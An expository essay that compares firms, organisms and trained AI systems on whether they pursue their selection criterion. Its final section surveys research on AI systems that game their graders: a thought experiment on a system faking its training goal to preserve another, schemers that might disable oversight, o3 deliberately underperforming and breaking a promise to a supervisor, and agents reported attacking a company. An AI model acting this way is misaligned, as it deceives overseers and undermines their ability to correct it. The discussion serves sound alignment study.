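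In the theory of strategic delegation, an owner who wants profit rewards his manager partly for sales, because rivals will cut their output in response. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested whether people acting as owners would do this. In Berlin, 72 students played the owners and managers of firms that competed in pairs for 15 "years". Each year, an owner could pay his manager according to profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Both managers saw both contracts before they chose their outputs.

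The market was the one from the earlier delegation example, with every price and quantity five times as large. If both managers sought profit, each would make 20 units and each owner would earn about 400 points. If only one owner offered the bonus, he should earn about 448, because his manager would make 28 units and the rival's only 16. Offering the bonus should also be the better choice if the rival offered it.

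The owners rarely offered the bonus. When the same two firms competed throughout, owners chose it 17.8 per cent of the time. When firms changed rivals every year, the figure was 16.1 per cent if managers set output four times a year and 26.7 per cent if they set it once a year.

The bonus failed because the rival's manager kept output high. When the same firms competed throughout and only one owner offered the bonus, the other firm's manager made 23 units on average. The manager with the bonus made about 24, and his owner earned only about 293 points. Given how the managers behaved, an owner did better by rewarding profit alone, whatever the rival did. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals and gave up some of their own pay to prevent it. If so, an owner cannot set a manager's goal by contract alone, because the manager already has goals of her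 own.

In the first year, before they had seen any results, 28 of the 36 owners chose the profit contract, so experience does not explain their first choices. They may have hoped to cooperate, or the profit contract may have seemed the natural choice. Their later choices look more like learning. In the markets where firms changed rivals every year and managers set output four times a year, every owner chose the profit contract in each of the last five years.

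Delegation theory's predictions were more accurate with a different contract. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which owners could reduce a manager's pay when the competitor's profit rose. Many used this contract to make their managers more aggressive. The owners in both experiments could have been seeking profit, even though they gave their managers different goals.

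### Better management in Indian textile plants

Between 2008 and 2010, a team including Nicholas Bloom and John Roberts ran an experiment with 17 firms near Mumbai that wove cotton fabric and had 28 plants between them. Randomly chosen plants received free management consulting. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reported the results.

The experiment itself covered 20 of the plants. Consultants spent a month examining each one and recommending improvements. In 14 plants, belonging to 11 firms, they stayed for another four months to help put the advice into practice. The other six plants, in the remaining six firms, served as a comparison. The consultants tracked 38 practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and keeping an organized stock of yarn. The 14 plants used about a quarter of these practices at the start and more than 60 per cent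 after the consulting.

Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, because they produced better cloth, worked more efficiently and held less stock. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants. The researchers estimated from changes in output, quality and stocks that profit rose by roughly $300,000 a year per plant. Consulting like this would have cost a firm perhaps $250,000, so it would have paid for itself in less than a year.

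These owners wanted profit and were missing out on a lot of it. Bloom and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of information. In the 2011 version of the study, they add that many firms had not heard of some practices or did not know what effect they would have. An owner who has never recorded defects can't see how much they cost him, so he may believe his quality is good enough. The experiment changed what owners knew without giving them a new goal, though the consultants' daily presence may also have made managers work harder.

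Competition had not removed the badly managed firms either. A well-run firm could take their customers only by growing, and its growth depended on how much time its owners had. Families usually ran these firms and were reluctant to trust outsiders with important decisions, so a family with two capable sons could not easily run ten plants. Winter had raised this problem when he asked what would make successful behaviour spread.

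Imitation did not make up for slow growth. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. People often said that plants had dropped practices because a manager had left or the directors had too little time.

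An owner may therefore know about a profitable practice and still lose it, because only one manager knew how to carry it out or because nobody has time to maintain it. The longer-term effect on results is less clear than the effect on practices. Bloom and colleagues reported in 2018 that the treated plants still performed significantly better. But in a brief from the same year, they wrote that treated firms used more looms and fewer workers over time, though neither difference was statistically significant.

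### An experiment on where the goal comes from

The interest in profit existed before each of these experiments began. The students wanted to earn money, the Indian owners already ran businesses, and Gode and Sunder programmed their traders to avoid losses. The researchers then changed what people knew, what they were paid for or the rules of the market, but none of the researchers let selection change anyone's goals.

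To test whether selection can spread a goal, an experimenter would need firms whose goals outlast their staff. Suppose 100 laboratory firms trade coloured tokens, and each has a written rule book. Three people run a firm for ten rounds, may change one rule, and then hand the book to the next three. Everyone gets the same fixed fee, so no one gains from the firm's success. After each shift, the experimenter closes the 20 firms with the fewest blue tokens and opens 20 new ones with copies of the rule books from the 20 firms with the most.

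Blue tokens take the place of profit because participants would probably already have the idea of profit from ordinary life. The experimenter would not tell anyone that blue tokens matter, but would vary the first rule books. Some would give staff the goal of collecting blue tokens, and others the goal of collecting red ones or making as many trades as possible. The rest would contain only fixed rules, such as "always swap two reds for a blue".

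A second set of 100 firms would start with the same rule books, but the experimenter would pick at random which firms to close and which to copy. If the goal of collecting blue tokens became equally common in both sets, selection would not be the reason. The experimenter could also keep the exchange rates between colours constant in some markets and change them often in others. If Winter was right about changing conditions, firms that aim at blue tokens should do better than firms with a good fixed rule only where rates change.

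The same experiment could test whether the goal is final or instrumental. Some of the first rule books could read "collect blue tokens", and others "keep the firm open, and collect blue tokens because firms with few of them close". After the last shift, the experimenter would promise every firm that it will stay open however few blue tokens it holds, as the rich uncle promised Ines, and then let the staff trade for another ten rounds. Only staff with the second kind of book would then have a reason to stop collecting.

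## Why organisms do not aim at fitness and firms can aim at profit

The staff of those laboratory firms would find their goal in a rule book, whereas a fox inherits only mechanisms such as hunger, fear and care for its young. Many evolutionary psychologists think that people, too, inherit such mechanisms and no general aim of leaving descendants.

### Carrying out adaptations

Some who applied Darwin's theory to people disagreed. The biologist Alexander (1979) identified a person's own best interest with reproductive success. Paul Turke and Laura Betzig predicted in 1985 that people would act in ways designed to maximize reproductive success, and they reported that men of higher rank on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk had more children.

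The anthropologist Donald Symons objected that such findings reveal little about design. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) uses the term *adaptation* for a feature that spread because its design gave it an advantage over the alternatives. One individual's number of offspring is a poor guide to that advantage, since lightning may kill the better built of two foxes. The men on Ifaluk may simply have wanted rank, and rank may have helped them to marry and feed a family. The correlation would then appear even if none of them was trying to have as many children as possible.

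Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions cannot explain an organism's design, because the selection that produced it happened in the past. An organism behaves adaptively today only to the extent that its surroundings resemble those of its ancestors, or by chance. In *The Adapted Mind* (1992), they call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste. If our taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because the taste for calories developed when calories were scarce.

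Victor's accountant also just carries out instructions, adding and subtracting to produce a profit forecast. Carrying out a procedure is therefore compatible with aiming at something, which is a fair objection to the slogan. But the accountant's procedure represents profit, so if flour becomes more expensive, his forecast falls and Victor changes his price. Nothing in a taste bud represents descendants, so its response to sugar stays the same when sugar stops helping the organism reproduce. As Samuelson and Swinkels argued, selection can change a taste much more easily than it can supply the knowledge that would make the taste unnecessary.

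### People who know what fitness is

A fox presumably has no concept of fitness. Biologists have been explaining the concept to people for about a century, but knowing about fitness has not made people pursue it. According to United Nations estimates from 2024, women in more than half of the world's countries have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population constant. In South Korea the figure for 2023 was 0.72. At that rate, 100 adults, half of them women, will have 36 children and 13 grandchildren. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has explained evolution to a wide audience, wrote in 1997 that he had so far chosen not to have children and was untroubled by what this meant for his genes.

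Anna Goodman and two colleagues found in 2012 that small families led to fewer descendants in later generations, even though children from these families did better at school and earned more. They used records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. They were testing whether a small family could be a good way to leave descendants because parents can do more for each child.

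Alexander had allowed for some of this. He wrote that in a rapidly changing environment people's interests may lie in "surrogates" of reproductive success, and that pleasures are tied to reproduction only if we interpret them in terms of past environments. A successful career might be such a surrogate. But if a childless banker counts as pursuing reproductive success through her career, Alexander and Symons disagree mainly about what to call her goal.

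Contraception gives a more direct test. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for telling goal-directed action from habit. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. If it keeps pressing after the experimenter makes the food unattractive, it is acting out of habit. A goal-directed rat should also notice if pressing the lever no longer produces food. Okasha thinks this second criterion is too demanding for animals in general, but people easily meet it. Couples use contraception so that sex will not produce children. If they wanted sex only as a means to children, they would lose interest in it.

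The wish for children is a harder case, because a couple who go through years of fertility treatment are aiming at something much closer to the selection criterion than food or sex. Most couples stop at two or three children, but they could still be aiming at descendants, just as the baker who stopped looking for a better price at $150 a day was still aiming at profit. The substitutes people accept are better evidence of what they want. Some couples adopt, which gives them a child to raise but no genetic descendant. A man who wanted descendants would pay to donate sperm, since it could give him many for very little effort, yet few men try to donate even though many sperm banks pay their donors.

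A few men may come close to aiming at fitness. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating sperm to new parents. He said he wanted to help people who could not have children, so even his goal is open to dispute. We also don't need to assume that ordinary parents secretly want descendants. *Response to Buller*, a reply to a philosophical critic of evolutionary psychology, claims that the field's explanations mostly agree with common sense about people's motives.

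Selection may now be strengthening the wish for children. When sex reliably led to children, wanting them made less difference. With contraception, people who want children have more of them than people who don't, so the wish should spread if children tend to inherit it. In a 1999 study of Danish twins, Hans-Peter Kohler and two colleagues reported that genes seemed to affect family size more in periods when couples could control it. Even then, selection might spread a love of babies rather than an interest in great-grandchildren.

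### Treating an organism as an agent

Biologists often write as if animals were trying to leave descendants. They may explain that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste food on them. Okasha points out that "goal" in such an explanation refers to what the behaviour is for in evolution, not to its proximate cause. Some economists took up this way of thinking too. Vromen's *Allusions to Evolution* (2011) describes how Gordon Tullock and Gary Becker carried the assumption of maximization into biology, although Friedman had held back from urging biologists to adopt it.

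Treating organisms as choosers can lead to wrong predictions. In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized the rule of thumb that selection will favour whatever trait a rational agent would choose if it wanted the highest fitness. Suppose animals meet in pairs and each would have 2 young if neither helped. An animal that helps has 1 fewer, and its partner has 3 more. Whatever its partner does, an animal has more young if it does not help, so a rational agent that cared only about how many young it had would not help.

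But suppose matching is assortative, as in Alger and Weibull's model, so that helpers meet helpers three-quarters of the time and other animals meet them only a quarter of the time. Helpers then have 3.25 young on average and the others have 2.75, so helping spreads. Sober's conclusion depends on the principle that one should take the action that is better whatever others do, and he acknowledged that some decision theorists reject it. One can also keep the rule of thumb by changing the goal. An agent that valued its partner's young half as much as its own would help, because it would lose 1 and count its partner's gain as 1.5. But the biologist would have to work out what selection favours before knowing which goal to attribute to the animal.

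*Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, Birch's review of an earlier book by Okasha, describes an example from Robson in which selection works against animals that try to have the most young. Good and bad years are equally likely. Members of one type all have 9 young in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Members of the other type have either 8 young or 1, decided by a separate coin toss for each animal. Any single animal should prefer to be of the first type, since the odds are the same and the better result is higher. But a bad year hits all members of the first type together, so over five good years and five bad ones that type grows about 59,000-fold, while the second type averages 4.5 young every year and grows about 3.4 million-fold.

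Okasha thinks that biologists may still treat an organism as an agent if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. He calls this *unity of purpose*. Sometimes an organism lacks it. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys all their sperm carrying a Y chromosome. This helps the variant spread but leaves the fly with far less sperm. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into the sheep, but the ant gains nothing. A biologist who looked for one goal behind everything the fly or the ant does would misunderstand them.

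Unity of purpose does not require an organism to represent its goal. In Okasha's example, *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan the route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Marta's bakery also looked well planned, although she had never calculated a profit.

A fox therefore has much more unity of purpose than a company, even though the company can aim at profit and the fox does not aim at having descendants. The branch manager who put off a repair to earn her bonus worked against the bakery chain, as the X chromosome works against the fly. A buyer who takes bribes from a flour supplier makes the chain act for the supplier's benefit, as the fluke makes the ant act for the fluke's. Organisms have evolved ways to suppress most of their internal conflicts, whereas firms have to rely on auditors,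 contracts and dismissals. An explicit profit target helps because auditors can check decisions against it.

### What firms inherit

Selection can spread a goal among firms only if something carries the goal from one firm to another. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, borrow two terms from the philosophy of biology. A *replicator*, such as a gene, can give rise to copies of itself. An *interactor*, such as a fox, is a whole whose interactions with its environment affect how many copies its replicators leave. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that routines are replicators and the firm is their interactor.

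On this account, a routine is a disposition, not the behaviour itself. A bakery's way of handling the Saturday queue still exists on Tuesday, when nobody is using it. It depends on several people's habits, each of which sets off the next. When the assistant calls out an order, the baker reaches for the right tray. If either leaves, a newcomer has to learn their habit before the routine works again.

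According to Hodgson and Knudsen, a firm qualifies as an interactor partly because its routines will probably disappear if it closes. The employees' personal habits will not, so those habits are not part of the firm in this sense. The firm's success also affects how common its routines become, through the expansion and imitation that Winter asked about. Consultants, laws, and employees who change jobs can also spread routines. Copies of routines are much less accurate than copies of genes, because an imitator sees only the behaviour and has to rebuild the habits behind it. Even a firm that buys another seldom keeps the acquired firm's routines intact.

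Hodgson and Knudsen write about routines, and a goal fits their scheme less neatly. The bakery's practice of checking a forecast before every purchase is a routine, and it will end if the bakery closes. But the written net present value rule is also in textbooks and in thousands of other firms, and Ines can adopt it from Victor without baking the way he does. This makes an explicit goal easy to spread. It is also hard for competition to remove, because a bankruptcy eliminates one user of the rule but leaves the rule available to the next founder.

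### Conditions for aiming at the criterion

The table compares firms with organisms on seven conditions that could affect whether an agent adopts its selection criterion as a goal.

| Condition | Firms and profit | Organisms and reproductive success |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent measure the criterion within its life? | Yes, approximately | It may see its young, but most later descendants come after its death |
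| How fast and how often does feedback come? | Daily takings and quarterly accounts | A few births or breeding seasons, with results years later |
| Does the agent have the concept? | Its managers do | Only humans do, and only recently |
| Did its makers want the criterion? | Founders and investors usually want money | Wild organisms have no makers, and breeders usually want something else |
| Can the goal spread apart from particular routines? | Yes, as a written rule or a bonus formula | Not through genes, but partly through human culture |
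| Do backers choose on declared aims? | Investors and lenders often do | Hardly ever, though some people ask a partner about wanting children |
| How often do conditions make old behaviour unprofitable or unfit? | Often within a few years | Usually over many generations, but much faster for modern humans |

**Measurement and feedback.** Robson's small-sample problem is usually milder for firms than for parents. Parents also wait decades to learn how many grandchildren they will have, and some firms face similarly long delays. A company developing a medicine may wait more than ten years for its first sale, so we should expect it to rely more on proxies, such as the number of trials completed.

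An agent can't represent the criterion that selects it without at least a crude concept of that criterion. Foxes have no concept of fitness, so they can't aim at it. Having the concept is not enough, though, since people who understand fitness still use contraception and choose to have small families.

What makers want affects an agent's goals only if they have some way to give the agent those goals. Dairy farmers have bred cows that give a great deal of milk, but no cow wants to give milk. A breeder can only choose which animals reproduce, so he gets whatever inherited traits happen to raise the yield. The founder of a firm, by contrast, can write the goal down, explain it to her manager and dismiss him if he ignores it.

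Genes can pass on a liking for sweet food because the tongue can detect sweetness. They can't pass on a desire for descendants in the same way, because descendants have no physical signature that the senses could detect. Human culture can spread rules in words, and some religious communities encourage large families. The Hutterites, a farming community in North America, averaged about ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century. This is probably the closest that organisms come to a firm's written target, although the Hutterites were trying to obey God rather than to maximize their descendants.

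Some of the earlier models showed that investors can turn away firms like Ines's before competition has any effect. But founders can misstate their goals, and Ines could claim to be like Victor to get investors' money. She would then have to show them profits, which gives her another reason to pursue profit as a means. A fox has no similar reason to pursue fitness, because it can't get more food by promising to raise more cubs.

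A proxy is safer to rely on when the conditions that make it work don't change. A full stomach has helped foxes raise young for as long as there have been foxes, so a fox can rely on this proxy for fitness more safely than Marta could rely on her habit, which failed as soon as flour became expensive.

Modern humans meet several of these conditions. They have the concept, they can count their children and their surroundings change quickly. They still mostly don't aim at reproductive success, so something else must matter.

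One likely reason is that profit is more often useful for other purposes than descendants are. Ines can use profit to create jobs for her sons, a city can use it to lower taxes, and a foundation can use it to fund research. Anyone who understands what keeps a firm open therefore has a reason to pursue profit, whatever else she wants. More children usually leave a modern couple with less time and money for their other aims. Children were more useful in many farming societies, where they worked from an early age and later supported their parents. The demographer John Caldwell argued in 1976 that people had large families where wealth flowed from children to parents, and small ones where it flowed the other way. If he was right, people do try to have many children as a means to other goals when children add to their wealth.

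### Do firms aim at profit because people want money?

The strongest objection to explaining firms' pursuit of profit by selection is that the explanation is unnecessary, because people wanted money before there were companies and start companies to get it. A bakery may have a profit forecast on the day it opens, before any competitor has failed. Wilson recalls that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized their colleagues in 1979 for assuming that every trait has an adaptive explanation. A firm's profit target may be a trait that selection did not produce. Much of the evidence fits this view. Business schools probably taught many firms to use net present value, and the Indian mill owners wanted profit even though they were failing to earn much of what they could have.

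In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) answer a more general version of the objection, that human intentions exclude selection. They argue that people deliberately create new variants, such as a new kind of firm, and selection determines which variants last and which ones others imitate. This is right, but it shows only that selection could have shaped firms' goals.

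The objection also omits a step, because people who want money for themselves do not necessarily want their firm to make a profit. A firm aims at profit only if accounts, contracts and the threat of dismissal make its decisions serve that end. Human desire explains why somebody would invent these arrangements, and selection may help to explain why they became common and why, in many firms, a crude aim such as keeping the tin full gave way to more exact ones.

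How much selection can add depends on what new firms inherit. Suppose half of all bakery founders care most about money and write a rule that puts profit first. Each year 5 per cent of their bakeries close, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A new bakery replaces each one that closes. If each founder writes her own rule, the share of profit-first bakeries rises from a half to two-thirds and stays there. If new bakeries instead copy the rules of surviving ones, the share passes 90 per cent after about 40 years and keeps rising. The founders' wishes account for most of the result in the first case, but only for the starting share in the second.

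These closure rates are invented, and the real difference could be the reverse. The worker-managed firms in Uruguay closed less often than conventional ones. If firms that put profit first don't survive longer or grow faster, selection cannot explain why there are so many of them.

A third explanation is that people adopt the criterion because they understand that they must meet it to last. Political parties need votes, so they commission polls and choose policies to win them, because their members know that a party without votes will achieve little. Ines learned to watch her profits in the same way. Unlike the first explanation, this one doesn't require people to want the criterion itself beforehand. It also doesn't require any party or bakery to fail, as long as people can foresee that it would fail without votes or profit.

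A researcher could separate these explanations by recording the aims of every firm that opens in a trade in a given year and following those firms for several decades.

- If founders' wishes explain the goal, firms that put profit first should be about as common among the survivors as among all the firms that opened.
- If selection spreads the goal, they should become more common because firms with other aims close sooner or grow more slowly.
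- If firms learn, they should become more common because surviving firms change their rules.

The researcher would also want cases in which the owners' wishes change but competition does not. Suppose Victor leaves his bakery to a nephew who cares only about music. If the nephew changes the profit rule and the bakery does as well as before, the rule depended on Victor. If he has to restore the rule after a year of losses, competition is keeping it in place. The experiment with blue tokens would better separate the effect of competition from that of people's wishes, because no participant would arrive wanting blue tokens.

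Without evidence of this kind, human desire better explains where the goal came from. Selection may have spread the goal and made it more exact, but we don't know how much. Desire and selection also depend on each other, since competition is stronger when many people start firms to make money.

### Is profit also a proxy?

The opposite objection is that firms resemble organisms more than the table suggests. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water in response to changes in light, though the advantage probably comes from something that goes with the light, such as fewer predators. Profit can be to a firm what light is to the plankton if the selection criterion is survival, as in Dutta and Radner's model. Real firms can also survive on very little profit. Many airlines kept flying even though the world's airlines together earned net profits of less than 1 per cent of their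 revenue between 1945 and 2000, and lost more than all of those profits in the next ten years.

If routines are the replicators, profit is even further from being the selection criterion. A routine spreads when other firms copy it, whether or not it helps them. Consultants could spread a fashionable kind of meeting through an industry without raising any of its firms' profits, much as the fly's X chromosome can spread without helping the fly. Hardly any firm aims to have its routines copied as widely as possible. A company that sells franchises comes close, but it usually wants the copies for the fees they bring.

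This objection is right that a firm with a profit target may be aiming at a proxy, but the proxy is unusually close to what it stands for. A bakery's capital next year is its current capital plus its profit and anything the owner puts in, minus what it pays her. The baker can use this sum to estimate how long she could survive a bad season, whereas a planktonic organism cannot work out how light affects its chance of being eaten.

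A firm can also replace its proxy. If the owners of the bakery chain learn that large payouts are putting it at risk, they can vote to build a reserve and make survival the new target. People who learn that sugar harms them can eat less of it, but they can't simply decide to stop liking it. Owners like Victor, who want payouts for their own sake, may still keep payouts as the target even if they understand the risk.

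## Trained AI systems and the score that shapes them

The owners of the bakery chain can vote to pursue survival instead of profit. The developers of an AI system can change the criterion that shapes it just as freely, but they can't give it a goal just by deciding to, because whatever goal it has comes partly from its training.

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these numbers so that the network predicts text well. Many then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person or a program, such as one that runs tests on computer code. The score serves as the selection criterion because it determines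 which behaviours persist.

### How far training resembles selection

In 1997, the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a single learner can change, on average, in the same way as a population under selection. Suppose a program answers complaints to a bakery with a refund half the time and an apology half the time. Customers rate refunds at 0.8 and apologies at 0.4. After each reply, the program moves the probability of giving that reply again towards 1, by a tenth of the rating multiplied by the distance left. A refund raises the probability of the next refund to 54 per cent, and an apology lowers it to 48 per cent, so on average it rises to 51 per cent. If *p* is the probability of a refund, the average change is

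0.1 × *p* × (rating of a refund − average rating).

A population changes in nearly the same way if its more successful members multiply faster. If half the bakeries in a country gave refunds and grew by 8 per cent a year while the rest grew by 4 per cent, the first group's share of the trade would also rise to about 51 per cent after one year.

But training adjusts one network, with nothing multiplying or failing inside the program, so it is closer to Vromen's learning within a firm than to selection between firms. The algorithm also estimates which way to change each number in the network to raise the score, whereas mutations occur without regard to their effects. The same numbers are used for many tasks, so an adjustment that improves the code the model writes may also change how it answers a question about bread.

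Training can also stop. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that an agent with a training cut-off continues to act after it has stopped learning, whereas people learn and act at the same time. A firm is subject to market selection for as long as it trades. Customers still choose between finished AI systems, but this is selection by sales, which may have little to do with the grader's score.

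### Wanting the score or wanting something else

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained system would have a goal of its own. They distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. Designers have optimized a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap does not optimize for anything. In the paper's sense, a system optimizes for something only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

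That objective may be a proxy. In one of their examples, developers reward a system for reaching doors in a series of mazes, and every door is red. A system that aims at doors will score as well as one that aims at red things. If the developers then paint the doors blue and put other red objects in the mazes, the second system will skilfully find its way to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with people who decide not to have children, although they warn that the comparison with evolution is only an "evocative analogy".

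A system might also learn what its developers reward and pursue it as a means to a different goal. Suppose a system runs through a maze five times. It wants to reach corner B as often as possible, but the developers reward corner A. They train it only during the first two runs, and if it goes to B in either of them, training changes its goal to A. If it goes to B on the first run, it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the other three runs. A system that understood this would go to A during training, much as Ines watches her margins until her uncle promises to cover every loss.

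According to Hubinger and colleagues, this requires a system that cares about what happens after the current run, knows roughly what training selects for, and expects the selection to end. They think many proxies could lead to such behaviour. Once a system scores well for instrumental reasons, training does little to change its goal, because a different goal would hardly change its score. Winter makes the same point about firms that act alike for different reasons. But a system that wanted the score itself would not have to spend effort looking for the moment when it could stop pursuing it. Without experiments, it is hard to say which consideration matters more.

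### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people had confused what reward does with what a trained system pursues. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not acting to get the button pressed, there is no such motive to strengthen. A clever robot that later learned about the button might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would shift its goals toward the button and away from rubbish, and it would then put less rubbish in bins.

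Turner also rejects the general inference that an agent aims at what it was selected for, because evolution selected animals for fitness without making them aim at it. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red things in the mazes with red doors.

The rubbish example depends on the robot learning about rubbish before it learns about reward, if it ever does. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may reason about what the grader will check, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that habit. Turner's essay did not address such models, and he has since accepted that their early knowledge of reward makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

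The essay also allows that training on a wide range of tasks may favour thoughts about reward. If training covers 100 kinds of task, knowing how to price bread helps with one, but working out what the grader rewards may help with all 100. Profit has a similar advantage as a goal for firms because it serves many different aims.

### Which motives would training select?

In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished systems that seek a high score for its own sake from systems that seek it to gain power later. The first kind resemble Victor, and the second resemble Ines with a much more ambitious plan for after the uncle's promise. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that training sophisticated, goal-pursuing systems with ordinary methods would produce the power-seeking kind. He based this estimate on his judgement of arguments, many of them like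 those of Hubinger and colleagues, rather than on measurement.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to organize these possibilities in 2025. They ask which patterns of thought would cause a model to act in ways that preserve those same patterns through training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to their article, describes three main candidates:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence over the finished system's behaviour for its own sake, or want something close to it, such as reward.
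- *Schemers* want that influence because it will give them power to use for some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* are collections of proxies that fit the training tasks, such as telling users what they want to hear or writing code that merely contains the answers to the tests.

If only one behavior gets the highest score, the best versions of all three will behave that way during training, but they may act very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable human oversight, whereas a kludge would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar plan competently.

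The follow-up also corrects the original account, whose model of selection leaves out the possibility that a system's motives depend mainly on how it reflects on them. It compares this with people, whose motives owe much to culture as well as to ancestral selection. If AI systems gain better memories and communicate more with each other, their motives may also change while people are using them. So we can use the model to list the motives that could survive training, but not to determine which of them a particular system has.

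### What models write about graders and tests

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published a study that included OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how o3's reasoning changed during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers tested saved versions of the model to see whether it would lie, cheat or deliberately do badly. The share of attempts in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

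OpenAI also counted a wider category called *metagaming*, which covers any reasoning about scoring or supervision from outside the task's story. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of test. In one test, the share of attempts with metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

Later training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent by the time of release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI does not know whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its old ones. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would prevent its release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misbehaviour, which here meant deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In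 ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

This is good evidence that the model represented its grader. It is weaker evidence about what the model was pursuing, because a model can mention a grader but act for some other reason, or try to satisfy a grader without mentioning it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

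Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed how the models behaved. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones, while another copy's documents said the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks their grader is said to prefer, the model is probably following the grader's preference. The documents had to give the grader and users opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it.

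The researchers applied this method to four saved versions of o3 from the same stretch of training, using three features of coding style and 14 tests. On average, later versions favored the grader more strongly over users, over OpenAI's leaders and over an invented European law. Results for conflicts between the other parties changed much less. The increase in favoring the grader was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

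In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
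|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Believing that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change. A supervisor who saw only the 9 per cent might conclude that the model valued its promises.

The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The grader's average influence on a feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the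 other.

These checks make it more likely that the method measures something real, but the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside other networks. Anthropic, another AI company, reported signs that its model Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where it didn't mention one. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so that representation seems to have guided what the model did. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company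 Hugging Face in July 2026 also took a persistent interest in their evaluation's scorer. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes an August investigation with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

### Pursuing a score as a means or for its own sake

The evidence so far shows that some models represent the score and pursue it in some tasks, but not whether they value it for itself or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure counts both, because a model that wants approval and a model that wants to avoid retraining would both follow the grader.

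What models write doesn't settle the matter either. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." That sounds like Victor, but the model might have learned from its training data that AI systems talk this way, or it might have used "grade" loosely to mean doing the task well. Or it might have taken the grader's wishes to be the real assignment, as a student may write what an examiner wants without valuing marks.

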